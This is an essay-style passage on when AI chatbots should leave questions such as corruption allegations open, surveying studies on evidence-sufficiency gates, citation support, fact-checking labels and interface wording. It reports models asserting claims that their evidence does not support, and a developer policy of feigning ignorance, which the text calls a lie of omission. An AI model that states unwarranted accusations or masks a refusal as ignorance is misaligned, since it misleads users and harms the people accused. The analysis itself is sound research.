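Suppose a system scores the evidence of corruption from 0 to 100 and calls an official corrupt at 80 or more. It calculates that Fable's score is between 30 and 40. This refutes the claim that his score is at least 80, but it doesn't show that he is honest. His score may be low only because the committee hasn't yet obtained his bank records.

Even if valuations prove that the documented payments to Fable came to less than $400,000, undocumented payments might bring the total to the $500,000 in the declared standard. So Jülich's contract has to specify how to treat missing evidence before the chatbot can deny that Fable received $500,000.

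On the confidence account, a low probability that a claim is true can justify answering "no" if the probability is calibrated. A low score for the strength of the evidence doesn't justify "no" by itself, because the evidence can be weak both for and against the claim. If a developer makes the system answer "no" whenever such a score falls below a threshold, the system will deny claims when it merely lacks evidence about them.

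### The design lemma

A company might still promise that its system will answer every question yes or no and always supply proper grounds. Jülich's *design lemma* states what that promise would involve. It assumes that:

- the system always answers, so that for every case in its declared scope it stops within the permitted time and returns yes or no;
- its certificates are sound, so that every yes comes with one that establishes the claim, and every no with one that establishes its negation;
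- each case leaves a finite record, and a program can check every certificate in it.

The lemma concludes that the system supplies a *decision procedure*, a method that settles every case in the scope and produces the grounds for its answer. The proof is short:

1. Choose any case in the scope and run the system on it.
2. Since the system always answers, it stops with yes or no.
3. Since its certificates are sound, the record contains one that establishes that answer.
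4. Since the record is finite, a program can check the certificates one by one until it finds a suitable one.
5. Return the answer together with that certificate.

These steps work for every case, so they are a decision procedure. If no such procedure exists within the system's limits, the system must therefore leave some cases open or answer them without sound certificates.

For some questions, keeping both promises is easy. A system that says whether whole numbers from 2 to one million are prime can certify "no" by giving two smaller factors. It can certify "yes" by showing that no smaller number from 2 to 1,000 divides the number, which takes at most 999 divisions. Measurements are harder. Suppose the threshold is $500,000, a benefit was worth exactly that much, and every valuation leaves a margin of error on both sides. However precise the valuation, its interval includes amounts below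 and above the threshold, so the comparison is never settled.

The lemma does not strictly apply to whether Fable was corrupt, because it requires certificates that *establish* an answer, and a committee's finding can be wrong. Jülich uses the case only to illustrate the rule that a chatbot must have adequate grounds for exactly one side.

### Three ways to avoid a third answer

Suppose that a system receives 1,000 allegations. It has sound certificates for answering yes to 200 and no to 300, and nothing that settles the other 500, of which 100 are in fact true. A company that doesn't want to return Undetermined has three alternatives:

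| Alternative | What happens to the 500 open cases | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertified verdicts | The system gives its best guess | If 80% of the guesses are right, 100 answers are wrong, and none of the 500 has proper grounds |
| Denial by default | The system answers no | The system denies 100 true allegations |
| Narrower scope | The company excludes them | 500 people get no verdict |

If a system gives verdicts without certificates, an accused person again can't find out what the accusation is based on. Such verdicts may be acceptable for quiz questions, but the company can no longer say that a certificate backs every answer.

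If the system answers "no" by default, readers can't tell whether it has refuted an allegation or found nothing either way. It would answer "no" 800 times, 300 times for the first reason and 500 for the second. The company could explain that "no" means only "not shown", but readers might still take it in its ordinary sense, that the allegation is false.

Narrowing a system's scope avoids false answers and is often sensible. One airline's timetable service needn't answer questions about another's flights. But a narrower scope can also make a system look better than it is. In the example, excluding the 500 open cases would reduce the share of Undetermined answers from 50% to zero without settling any allegations. Jülich imagines two chatbots whose abstention rates fall by the same amount, one because it has obtained new records and the other because its operator has excluded every question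 that needs a congressional finding. Only the first can settle more cases than before. Jülich would therefore require operators to tell users when a high-stakes question is outside the scope, and to count those questions separately.

Returning Undetermined keeps the 500 cases in scope and avoids claims about them that the evidence doesn't support, but it leaves 500 people without a yes or no.

### Is the lemma more than a restatement?

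A sceptic can fairly say that the lemma adds almost nothing to its assumptions. If a system answers every case and gives sound grounds each time, it already provides a way of answering every case with sound grounds. The proof only adds a search through the system's record. Jülich largely concedes this, and says the result matters more for the combination of promises it rules out than for its proof.

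It still helps buyers check what a company advertises. If a company says its system can give a certified verdict on any allegation of corruption, a buyer can ask for the method that settles every allegation. Such a method almost certainly doesn't exist, so the buyer can then ask which of the three compromises the company has made.

But the lemma doesn't identify which questions lack a decision procedure. Allegations lack one because evidence goes missing, and theorems about what computers can do show that some mathematical questions lack one too.

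### Putnam's ideal inquirers

Philosophers met a similar problem when they tried to define truth in terms of evidence. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam proposed that truth is idealized rational acceptability. Roughly, a claim is true if people would be justified in accepting it under ideal conditions for finding out. Jülich discusses an objection that Crispin Wright raised in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992), which runs roughly as follows:

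1. Suppose that even ideal inquirers would not be justified in accepting P.
2. By Putnam's definition, P is then not true.
3. If P is not true, its negation is true. This is how negation works in classical logic.
4. By Putnam's definition again, ideal inquirers would be justified in accepting the negation of P.

So ideal inquirers would always have an answer. They would be justified in accepting that Caesar had an even number of hairs when he crossed the Rubicon, or justified in accepting that he didn't. If they found no grounds for one answer, that would itself be grounds for the other, as under the closed-world assumption. In areas where nothing guarantees that we could settle every question, Wright recommends giving up the principle that every claim or its negation holds.

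Someone who thinks a claim can be true even if no possible evidence could establish it, as seems to be the case with Caesar's hairs, can more simply reject Putnam's definition. That allows for truth without evidence, but it doesn't help a company that has promised grounds for every yes and no, because grounds require evidence. The company has to give up the promise that every question will get a yes or a no. It can do so without changing its view of truth or logic. Jülich treats the comparison only as an analogy.

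### Questions that defeat any system that always answers

*On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) proves the kind of theorem that the design lemma requires. It shows that on some problems in basic arithmetic, any AI system that always answers, and that accepts every way of wording those problems, will give wrong answers infinitely often, even with unlimited time and memory.

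In one example, two chemotherapy treatments deliver a drug at rates a₁ and a₂ per second, and a patient needs a total dose of 1 in the shortest possible time. If a₁ is 1/10 and a₂ is 1/2, the answer is to use only the second treatment, for two seconds. If both rates are 1/2, any division of the two seconds between the treatments is equally good.

The trouble starts when a question describes a rate by a computer program that calculates it to any required precision. Different programs can describe the same number, just as 1 and 0.999… are the same number. A trap for the system can then work like this:

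1. Set a₁ to 1/2, and describe a₂ by a program that gives 1/2 as its approximation while it runs a copy of the AI system on this very question. (A standard technique lets a program refer to its own text.)
2. If the copy's answer uses the first treatment at all, the program makes a₂ very slightly larger than 1/2. Only the second treatment is then right.
3. If the answer uses only the second treatment, the program makes a₂ very slightly smaller. Only the first is then right.

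The change can be small enough to fit every approximation the program has already given, so any answer the system gives is wrong. Bastounis and colleagues calculate that anyone with access to a system's program could write a trillion questions on which it fails, each at most 3,312 symbols longer than the program if the programming language is MATLAB.

The result is called a paradox because some specialised system gets every problem right if each comes in only one wording, but errors appear when a system has to handle every equivalent wording. Checking the answers afterwards doesn't solve the problem either, since no checker, even a randomised one, can be right with probability above 1/2 on every input.

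A time limit does work. The system calculates both rates more and more precisely until it can tell which is larger, and then answers with a proof. If time runs out first, it answers "I don't know". It never gives a wrong answer, and if the rates differ, it will give the right one as long as the limit is long enough. If they are equal, it will answer "I don't know" however long it has. The limit in Jülich's contract has the same effect, and in both cases running out of time is no reason to answer "no".

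The theorem doesn't show that today's chatbots must make mistakes on ordinary questions. *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, a 2026 paper, doesn't apply it directly to language models, because it doesn't claim that they reason as consistently as the theorem requires. People also seldom describe a drug's rate by a program that reacts to the answer. The bribery question, by contrast, is open because nobody has released the bank record. A longer calculation won't produce that record, though it may reveal which of two rates is larger.

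## How well do systems that need evidence before answering perform?

If only a bank record can settle whether the minister took bribes, a chatbot should look for the record before it answers. An evidence gate enforces this. When a citizen asks about the minister, the system:

1. searches a collection, such as court files or the web, and retrieves the passages that look most relevant;
2. judges whether those passages settle the question;
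3. answers from them if they do, and otherwise returns Undetermined.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers from retrieved passages. The simplest way to carry out step 2 is to tell the model to abstain if the passages aren't enough. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) tested such an instruction on 12 models in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*. The models still answered between 40% and 99.3% of the questions for which the evidence was insufficient, depending on the model.

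A passage can be relevant without being enough to answer a question, and some questions can be answered only by combining several passages. Suppose one record shows a payment from an oil company to a trust, and another shows that the minister owns the trust. A judge that scores each record separately would find neither sufficient. *SURE-RAG* (2026) therefore treats sufficiency as a property of the whole set of passages.

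### Sufficient and insufficient documents

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define documents as sufficient if the information in them supports a plausible answer to the question. A document that says only that Ali lives in Paris is insufficient for answering which country he lives in, because he could live in Paris, Texas. It would be sufficient if it added that he took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend. Documents that contradict each other are normally insufficient.

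A system can apply this definition without knowing the right answer, so a live chatbot can use it. But documents can be sufficient under this definition even if they are wrong, as with a forged bank record.

To test whether a model could judge if documents were sufficient to answer a question, the researchers hand-labelled 115 difficult pairings of questions and documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched 93% of the labels. That accuracy may be too low for accusations, most of which probably lack sufficient documents. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 accusations have sufficient documents and the model is right 93% of the time about both kinds. It would let through 93 accusations with sufficient documents and 63 without, so about 40% of the resulting answers would lack proper grounds.

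The hand-labelled questions also show what models do when nothing stops them from answering:

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: wrong | Insufficient: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
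| Gemma 27B | 71.4% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

When the documents were insufficient, the leading models did much better on three larger sets of questions, getting 35% to 62% right. They had often learned the answer in training, and a guess on a yes-or-no question has an even chance of being right. A gate that always abstained when documents were insufficient would withhold all these right answers.

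Joren and colleagues therefore trained a simple statistical model to predict errors from a sufficiency label and the language model's own confidence, rather than requiring sufficient evidence for every answer. The system abstained when the predicted risk of error was too high. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2% to 10%. The gain varied a lot, and with Gemma on one set of multi-step reasoning questions, the sufficiency label added nothing.

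Documents can even make a model less likely to abstain. In one comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question when it had no documents, but on only 18.6% when it had some. Training Mistral 7B on examples that included "I don't know" lowered its abstention rate from around 10% to at most 2.2%. These models date from 2024 and are far behind today's, but the 2026 results from Chen and colleagues suggest that the problem persists.

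Chen and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual tests. If researchers create an "insufficient" case by deleting the key passage or attaching unrelated documents, a judge can spot it from superficial signs, such as fewer words in common with the question. The invented names in Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's experiment created a similar shortcut. When Chen and colleagues controlled for several of these signs, a program could still judge whether the evidence was sufficient before any model wrote an answer, taking 36.5 milliseconds per question, but no single signal worked on every dataset.

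### Does the answer depend on the documents?

A model may retrieve good documents and then answer from memory. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) test for this in *Twin Worlds* by changing the names. Suppose a chatbot reads three articles about a minister and concludes that he took bribes. The method then works like this:

1. Replace every name in the question and the articles with an invented one of the same type, so that the minister becomes, say, Elian Voss throughout.
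2. Ask the question again, and change any invented names in the new answer back to the originals.
3. Do this with three different sets of invented names.
4. Give the original answer if at least two of the three new answers match it. Otherwise abstain.

If the articles establish that the minister took bribes, they still do so when the minister is renamed Elian Voss. The new name should remove any influence from what the chatbot had learned about the real minister. In one of the paper's examples, a passage says that the footballer Gareth Bale spent much of his career as a winger, and the question asks for his position in his final season. The model answered "winger" all five times. With invented names, it twice replied that the passage gave no information, so the system abstained.

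The researchers compared this with a sufficiency gate based on the work of Joren and colleagues. With GPT-5.1, the results were:

| Method | Abstained on answerable questions (MIRAGE) | Abstained on unanswerable questions (FaithEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.6% | 5.1% |
| Sufficiency gate | 49.6% | 70.7% |
| Twin Worlds | 0.5% | 70.1% |

The gate and Twin Worlds abstained on about the same number of unanswerable questions, but the gate also abstained on half of the answerable ones. It did better with another model, LLaMA-4, abstaining on 14.4% of the answerable questions.

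The researchers also collected 200 unanswerable questions on which both the sufficiency score and agreement between samples favoured answering. Twin Worlds abstained on 71% of them. The two methods that had supplied those signals abstained on 11% and 9%, and the best of the remaining methods abstained on 31%. The 31% is the fairer comparison, because the researchers picked questions on which the other two methods failed.

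Twin Worlds needs three extra sets of answers and works best for questions about named people, places and organisations. It also can't catch a bad inference a model would make about anyone. For example, if the articles say only that the minister met an oil executive and bought a ranch that spring, a chatbot may accuse Elian Voss too.

### Checking one condition at a time

Documents often settle only part of a claim. For example, they may prove that a minister received money but not what it was for. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) presents a system that checks the parts of a scientific claim separately. A language model splits the claim into conditions, usually two to four, and marks the critical ones. A smaller model then scores how strongly each sentence of evidence supports or contradicts each condition. The system calls the claim refuted if the evidence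 contradicts any critical condition, and supported if the evidence supports all of them. Otherwise the verdict is "not enough information".

The system then applies a confidence threshold to this verdict. Its confidence is

the largest value of |support − contradiction| among the critical conditions

where support and contradiction are the highest scores that any sentence received.

Abdaljalil and colleagues report that abstaining often halves the error rate, but their results are much weaker when the models still answer most questions. On biomedical questions, withholding the least confident fifth of answers slightly raised the error rate for all six language models they tested. With GPT-4o-mini, it rose from 51.5% to 56.0%.

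The formula may be part of the cause. If the evidence strongly supports one condition and barely contradicts another, the system labels the claim refuted but takes its high confidence from the supported condition. Using the smallest value instead, which the paper mentions as an alternative, would base confidence on the least certain condition. The formula also gives 0 whether support and contradiction are both 0.05 or both 0.9, so it doesn't distinguish missing evidence from conflicting evidence.

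The results on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, are worse than they look. A version of the system that skipped the evidence check and always answered "not enough information" scored 100%, so every claim tested must have had that label. The full system gave that answer for only about 40% of the claims. Unless the labels were faulty, it reported support or contradiction that wasn't there for the other 60% or so.

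### What strict reliance on documents costs

The opposite mistake is to withhold an answer that the model could have given correctly. Fasolino (2026) measured this in *In RAG We Trust?* with a small Llama model (8 billion parameters) and 37 questions, mostly about well-known people and places. Each row below covers 147 runs.

| What the model received | Right | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages, with an instruction to use only those | 77.6% | 12.2% |
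| Three true but irrelevant passages, with the same instruction | 0% | 100% |
| No passages, with an instruction to use its own knowledge | 83.7% | 0% |

The model correctly answered that Colin Kaepernick played for the San Francisco 49ers when it had no passages, but answered "Not enough information" when the retrieved passages didn't include this fact. The 6-point gap between the first and last rows doesn't come from a strict comparison, because the instructions differed. Documents would also presumably help more with facts that the model had never learned.

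On the warrant account, all 147 abstentions in the middle row were correct, because irrelevant passages don't justify an answer. But at the accuracy it had without passages, the model could have answered about 123 of those questions correctly. Withholding those answers would be unhelpful to someone doing a quiz, but it is much easier to defend when the answer would be an accusation, because an accused minister can't examine what a model remembers.

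The perfect record of abstention is surprising because the models tested by Chen and colleagues answered so many questions without sufficient evidence. The passages probably explain much of the difference. It is easier to notice that a passage doesn't name Kaepernick's team when it is about a different subject than when it is about his career.

### Answers with a machine-checked proof

Ren (2026) comes closest to the checkable certificates that Jülich asks for. In *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, a language model answers questions about tables of data, and the system releases an answer only if Lean, a program that checks proofs, accepts a proof of it. One question asks which lunar crater in a table has the largest diameter:

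1. The model translates the question into a formal goal, which is to name the entry with the largest value in the diameter column.
2. The model requests that value. An ordinary program reads the table, returns 78 km for a crater called Cleopatra, and records the request.
3. A rule prepared in advance for this table states that the "name" column identifies each crater.
4. The model writes a proof from the value and the rule. If Lean accepts it, the system answers "Cleopatra". If every attempt fails, it abstains.

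The certificate shows that the answer follows from what the program read and from the rules for the table. It doesn't show that the table is accurate, that the rules are right or that the formal goal matches the question.

Ren tested the first limitation by changing Egypt's population in a table to 12 and leaving Yemen's at about 25 million. Without the proof requirement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked up both figures but still answered that Egypt had more people in all three runs. The proof-checked system answered Yemen, which matched the table but was false. A chatbot that repeated a captured committee's findings would be wrong in the same way.

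With formal goals prepared in advance, the system answered all 120 test questions correctly, compared with 114 for the same model using the same tools without proofs. The more realistic test is the one in which Sonnet had to translate each question itself:

| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Certified and right | 101 |
| Certified under a different but defensible reading of the question | 5 |
| Certified, with a fault in the test's own data or answer | 2 |
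| Certified but wrong | 4 |
| Abstained because Lean rejected the proof | 3 |
| Abstained because the model failed to complete a goal or proof | 5 |

The system therefore abstained on 8 of 120 questions (6.7%), and 4 of its 112 certified answers (3.6%) were plainly wrong. One of the wrong answers was to a question about the average market value of the top five oil and gas companies. The model left out "top five" and proved the average for all the oil and gas companies in the table. Lean can't detect this error because the proof is valid. When Ren reran nine of the failed cases with the stronger Claude Opus, two of the four errors remained.

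That is a low error rate, but the test was easy in that it used only questions selected for being clear and having an answer in the table. Every abstention therefore withheld an available answer, and the results are little guide to how the system would handle questions that a table doesn't answer.

### Do citations support the claims attached to them?

Most chatbots that search the web offer links instead of proofs, and a link gives a reader grounds for a claim only if the page supports it. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked this for 14 models in *Cited but Not Verified*, using a language model as the judge. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 did best and GPT-5 Mini worst.

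When researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. The researchers suggest that models mix up their sources when they have too many.

Their method is strict because it applies a link at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it and counts uncertain cases as unsupported. Other researchers report better results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a test in which the share of supported citations ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, cites a study that found insufficient support for about 11% of 98,020 claims. These studies differ in their systems, questions and scoring rules,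 so no single figure describes chatbots in general.

Automatic checkers make mistakes too. *GANDR* (2026) compared an automatic checker of legal answers with two law-trained annotators on 148 statements. About 80% of the checker's flags were correct, and it missed about one in eight of the statements that the annotators questioned. Claims of absence, such as "no court has convicted him", are a known difficulty because there may be no page to cite.

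Support from sources is still a useful sign that a claim is accurate. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that a chatbot's claims were less accurate when none of the pages it had cited or retrieved supported them.

### Missing evidence and conflicting evidence

Fact-checking datasets directly test whether a system can leave a claim open. AVeriTeC contains real claims that professional fact-checkers have investigated. Its four labels are supported, refuted, not enough evidence and conflicting evidence (*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, 2026). These labels correspond closely to Belnap's True, False, None and Both.

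Systems do very badly on the last two. In the second public competition on the dataset, no system scored above 0.1 on them, according to *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026). *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested four language models on 150 AVeriTeC claims with conflicting evidence. They called 21% to 48% of the claims supported or refuted, although the instructions allowed other verdicts. Mistral Small 4 made this error less often than some of the others but was the least accurate on claims that the evidence clearly supported or refuted, so a low rate of this error doesn't guarantee a good fact-checker.

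*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) found that models choose "refuted" too often on AVeriTeC. One possible cause, described in *LLMpedia* (2026), is that models without an explicit rule tend to treat evidence that doesn't mention a claim as evidence against it, in effect making the closed-world assumption by accident. To prevent this, *LLMpedia* allows "refuted" only when the evidence contains a statement that contradicts the claim, and includes three worked examples in the instructions.

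Conflicting evidence may need a different remedy. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) cites an experiment with small models in which telling the models to abstain worked well when evidence was missing, but not when it was misleading. A misleading article gives a model an answer to repeat, which it lacks when evidence is missing.

### Is judging sufficiency just another confidence estimate?

Most of these systems use a model to estimate whether the evidence is sufficient. The model reads the documents and produces a label or a number, which may be wrong. For example, *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) includes a judge that scores sufficiency from 0 to 1. A developer has to choose a threshold for such a score, and can use Chow's rule to choose it.

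The estimate can also fail on new material, as confidence scores do. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calibrated an evidence check on one dataset and attached it to a working question-answering system. The system made 142 claims for which it had retrieved no evidence, and the check didn't abstain on any of them. Most of the system's claims were remarks about missing context, which probably differed greatly from the calibration data.

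But a sufficiency score estimates whether the documents settle a question, while confidence estimates how likely an answer is to be true. If 95% of past ministers took bribes, a chatbot can be 95% confident that this one did and almost certain that its documents don't settle the matter. If someone has forged a bank record, the documents may appear to settle the matter even though the minister is innocent. These examples show that the two scores measure different things. The gains that Joren and colleagues got from combining the scores don't prove this, because two noisy measures of the same thing can also work better together.

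Other people can also check a judgement of sufficiency by reading the same passages, which a bare confidence score doesn't allow.

How useful warrant is therefore depends on the purpose. For someone who just wants as many right answers as possible, a strict gate is often a poor choice, because models can correctly answer many questions that their documents don't cover. Combining sufficiency with confidence makes more sense there. A chatbot shouldn't make an accusation without grounds, even a correct one, so withholding it is not a failure of the gate. Accusations that pass without sufficient evidence are more serious failures, and today's judges still let too many through to be the only check.

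## How should an interface show that a question is open?

When an evidence gate blocks an answer, the citizen who asked about the minister still gets a reply, and its wording affects what she believes about him. Suppose a chatbot has found a record of an oil company paying €40,000 into a trust. It doesn't know who owns the trust or what the money was for, and its confidence that the minister took bribes is 0.7. It could reply in at least four ways:

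| Design | Sample wording | What the citizen learns |
|---|---|---|
| Bare abstention | "I don't know." | The chatbot has no answer, for some unstated reason |
| Hedged verdict | "It is likely that the minister took bribes, although nobody has confirmed it." | The chatbot leans towards yes |
| Probability | "There is a 70% chance that the minister took bribes." | How far it leans |
| Status with a reason | "The records I found don't show whether the minister took bribes. An oil company paid €40,000 into a trust, but I found nothing on who owns the trust or what the money was for. The trust's registration and the company's letters could help to settle this." | What the chatbot found, what is missing and where to look |

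A bare "I don't know" is usually enough for a quiz question, but it doesn't show the citizen whether the chatbot searched the court files and found nothing or never searched them. It may also be a refusal rather than an abstention. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave, and the October version told them to answer as if they lacked information when a straight answer would reveal something they had to protect. In one example, a user tries to get the model to confirm that three chemicals make a weapon, and the approved reply is that the model isn't aware of any such use. The document calls this a lie of omission. There may be good reasons for it, but if a chatbot abstains and refuses in the same words, people can't reliably learn anything about the evidence from "I don't know".

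The 70% looks like a measurement, but the citizen can't tell whether it comes from records about this minister or from a base rate. OpenAI told its models not to give percentages unless asked. That avoids false precision, but it leaves the models with phrases like "I think" and "it might be", which also have problems.

### Why "it is likely that" can work as a verdict

In Jülich's story about Brat Fable and the oil leases, a citizen asks for a judgement on the whole allegation. A conventional chatbot might reduce the whole record to one score and reply "It is likely that..." before the committee has reported, although no official finding yet links any money to the leases.

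Calling a claim "likely" also requires grounds. Someone who says the minister likely took bribes asserts without qualification that the evidence favours his guilt. If the chatbot's score rests on a base rate or a model's unexplained estimate, the chatbot has no warrant for that assertion either.

Readers also disagree about how strong such words are. In 1951, US intelligence analysts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Since trained analysts differed that much about a phrase they had agreed on, citizens will probably also differ about what a chatbot's wording means.

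Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, separates hedges that tie a claim to evidence, such as "some studies suggest", from "performed hesitancy", which sounds uncertain without giving a basis for the uncertainty. Performed hesitancy was twice as dense in 75 argumentative texts by language models as in 150 by people. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the prompt told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty and the human writers had no such instruction. But the distinction is a good test for a chatbot's wording. The chatbot gives the citizen something to check if it says "the payment records are incomplete", but not if it says "this is a complex and evolving situation", which fits almost any question.

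Jülich's sample reply begins with a statement that the chatbot isn't entitled to assert either that the secretary engaged in serious corruption or that he didn't. It then lists what the record establishes and what it doesn't. Covering both sides in the first sentence matters because readers could take "I can't say that he was corrupt" as a hint that he was or as a polite denial.

### Five reasons for leaving a question open

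Jülich requires a system that returns Undetermined to also show at least one of five classes of reason. The definitions below are Jülich's, while the examples and next steps are illustrations.

| Reason class | Meaning | Example | What the citizen can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Eligible public grounds are absent or too weak for either answer | No record shows who owns the trust | Request the trust's registration, or wait for an inquiry |
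| Inadequate grounds | A requirement such as known origin or relevance to the case isn't met | The only ledger is a leak that nobody has authenticated | Ask whether a court or auditor can authenticate it |
| Inconclusive bounds | The certified range doesn't settle the comparison | A painting the minister received is worth €8,000 to €12,000, and the threshold is €10,000 | Ask for a better valuation, or ask who set the threshold |
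| Exhausted resources | The system hit its limits before it found a sufficient certificate | The search stopped with half the court files unread | Ask the operator to run it again with a higher limit |
| Conflict | Adequate grounds support both yes and no | Two official inquiries reached opposite findings | Compare the findings, and look for a body that can decide between them |

If the interface doesn't show why the question is open, the citizen may waste her time. If the search ran out of time, she might spend weeks requesting records that a second search would have found in minutes. If the records aren't public, she might repeat a search that can't find them.

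More than one class can apply to the same question. In Fable's case, the size of the benefit is open both because transfer records are missing and because the certified range includes the threshold. The chatbot lists the reasons for each requirement separately, so a reader can see that nobody disputes who awarded the leases.

"Inadequate grounds" seems too broad to help on its own. It covers an unauthenticated ledger, a report about the wrong lease, an allegation for which nobody has a defensible standard, and a sentence that the system can't match to a definite claim. The citizen's next step differs in each case, so the interface should name the particular failure. Jülich partly allows for this by requiring the system to tell affected users, in a form they can use, which conditions blocked an answer.

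"Missing evidence" is similarly ambiguous, since the record may not exist or the system may have failed to find it. In a footnote, Jülich recommends logging whether a gap comes from the world, from the system's own processing or from a conflict. This is worth showing to users too. "No public record names the trust's owner" is a much stronger claim than "I found no owner in these two registers", and a chatbot will rarely have grounds for the stronger one.

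The stated reason for withholding an answer can also be wrong. Fact-checking systems are very bad at distinguishing missing evidence from conflicting evidence, so a chatbot that guessed the type of reason would often mislead people. The system should take the type of reason from the check that failed, not ask a language model to explain the abstention afterwards.

### The comparison with credit refusals

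Jülich compares the duty to give reasons with Regulation B, the US rule on notices to people who are denied credit. A lender that rejects an applicant must give specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't just cite its internal policies or say that she failed to reach a qualifying score, as in "you scored 580". It has to give a reason such as "your income is too low for the amount you requested".

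By that standard, "my confidence was 0.7 and my threshold is 0.9" doesn't explain an abstention. A system that abstains only because a score is low may therefore have no acceptable reason to give. The official commentary on the regulation adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, which is sensible advice for interface designers too.

The regulation's rule on incomplete applications is an even closer parallel. If information is missing, the lender can keep the application open instead of refusing it, and write to tell the applicant what it needs and by when. But an applicant usually has the missing document, such as a payslip, whereas the citizen doesn't have the trust's papers. The lender also writes to the person the decision concerns, while a chatbot replies to whoever asked, so the minister may never see what it wrote.

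### What developers tell their models

In October 2025, OpenAI ranked the possible outcomes of a question from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

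Unlike an open rubric, the ranking has no numbers, so it can't tell a model when to hedge. Adding numbers to it extends Chow's rule to a third choice. Let a confident right answer earn 1, a hedged right answer h, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −k and a confident wrong answer −L. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected scores are

- p − L(1 − p) for a flat answer
- hp − k(1 − p) for a hedged answer
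- 0 for no answer.

Suppose the question is when a bridge opened, with h = 0.7, k = 1 and L = 4. The model should withhold its answer if p is below about 0.59, say "I think it was 1932" if p is between 0.59 and 0.91, and give the date without hedging if p is higher.

A hedge does much less to protect a person who is accused. If a hedged false accusation is nearly as harmful as a flat one, k might be 3.5, and hedging is then never the best choice. The model should withhold below 0.8 and answer flatly above it. In general, hedging is sometimes best only if k < hL, that is, if the hedge removes a larger share of the harm from a wrong answer than of the value from a right one. It removes 75% of the harm and 30% of the value for the bridge, but only 12.5% of the harm for the accusation. So even on the confidence account, if "it is likely that" works as a verdict, a chatbot has little reason to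 use it about a named person.

The ranking fits the confidence account because it depends only on whether an answer is right and how firmly the model gives it. The account also fits OpenAI's rule of thumb that models should express uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does, and more explicitly when the stakes are high.

Other parts of the document fit the other two accounts. Its list of causes of uncertainty includes questions with no definitive answer because of "the nature of the world", such as those about private information and historical counterfactuals. Some philosophers think certain counterfactuals lack a truth value, but private information is only evidence the model doesn't have.

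One of OpenAI's worked examples comes close to the warrant account. Somebody asks why one company wants to buy another. The approved reply gives the reasons that reports suggest, adds a possible one, and notes that neither company has confirmed anything. OpenAI marks an unqualified explanation as a violation, along with a reply that says only that it's all speculation.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, makes calibration part of honesty. Claude should acknowledge when it is uncertain or lacks knowledge, and shouldn't convey more or less confidence than it has. This applies the confidence account to tone as well as numbers. Under the constitution, Claude should also avoid hedging everything, and shouldn't treat an unhelpful reply as automatically safe.

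Askell and Carlsmith also want people's trust in AI to respond to whether it is warranted. They compare this trust to relying on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, which people can reasonably do without checking each claim. Despite its apparent resemblance to the warrant account, their idea is closer to Goldman's reliabilism than to Jülich's certificates. A model could follow this guidance perfectly and still tell a citizen, with well-calibrated confidence, that a minister probably took bribes.

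### Do people check the sources?

A status with a reason is more useful if the citizen follows it up. *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (Knor, Reiss and colleagues, April 2026) gives designers little reason to expect that. The researchers tested 1,417 participants in Germany with political search queries about the 2024 European elections, varying the topic, the accuracy of the answer, the cited sources and any disclaimer about verification. Participants mainly chose to verify answers they already doubted. Neither disclaimers nor cited sources made them significantly more likely to do so, and highly credible sources made them less likely to, whether or not they trusted those sources.

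The experiment measured choices in a survey, and people may check even less when they are busy. It also tested answers rather than abstentions. A reply that openly leaves the question unsettled might make people doubtful enough to check, but that needs its own test. Meanwhile, an interface shouldn't hide anything important behind a link. If the question is open because nobody knows who owns the trust, the reply itself should say so. Jülich applies the same rule to yes and no answers, which must name their decisive grounds in the reply as well as point to a certificate.

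Reference links and citations can also increase trust in AI search results even when the links are wrong or invented. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) found this in a preregistered experiment with a sample representative of the US population. But in Sohn et al. (2025), people who checked a source and found that it didn't support the answer reported much lower trust.

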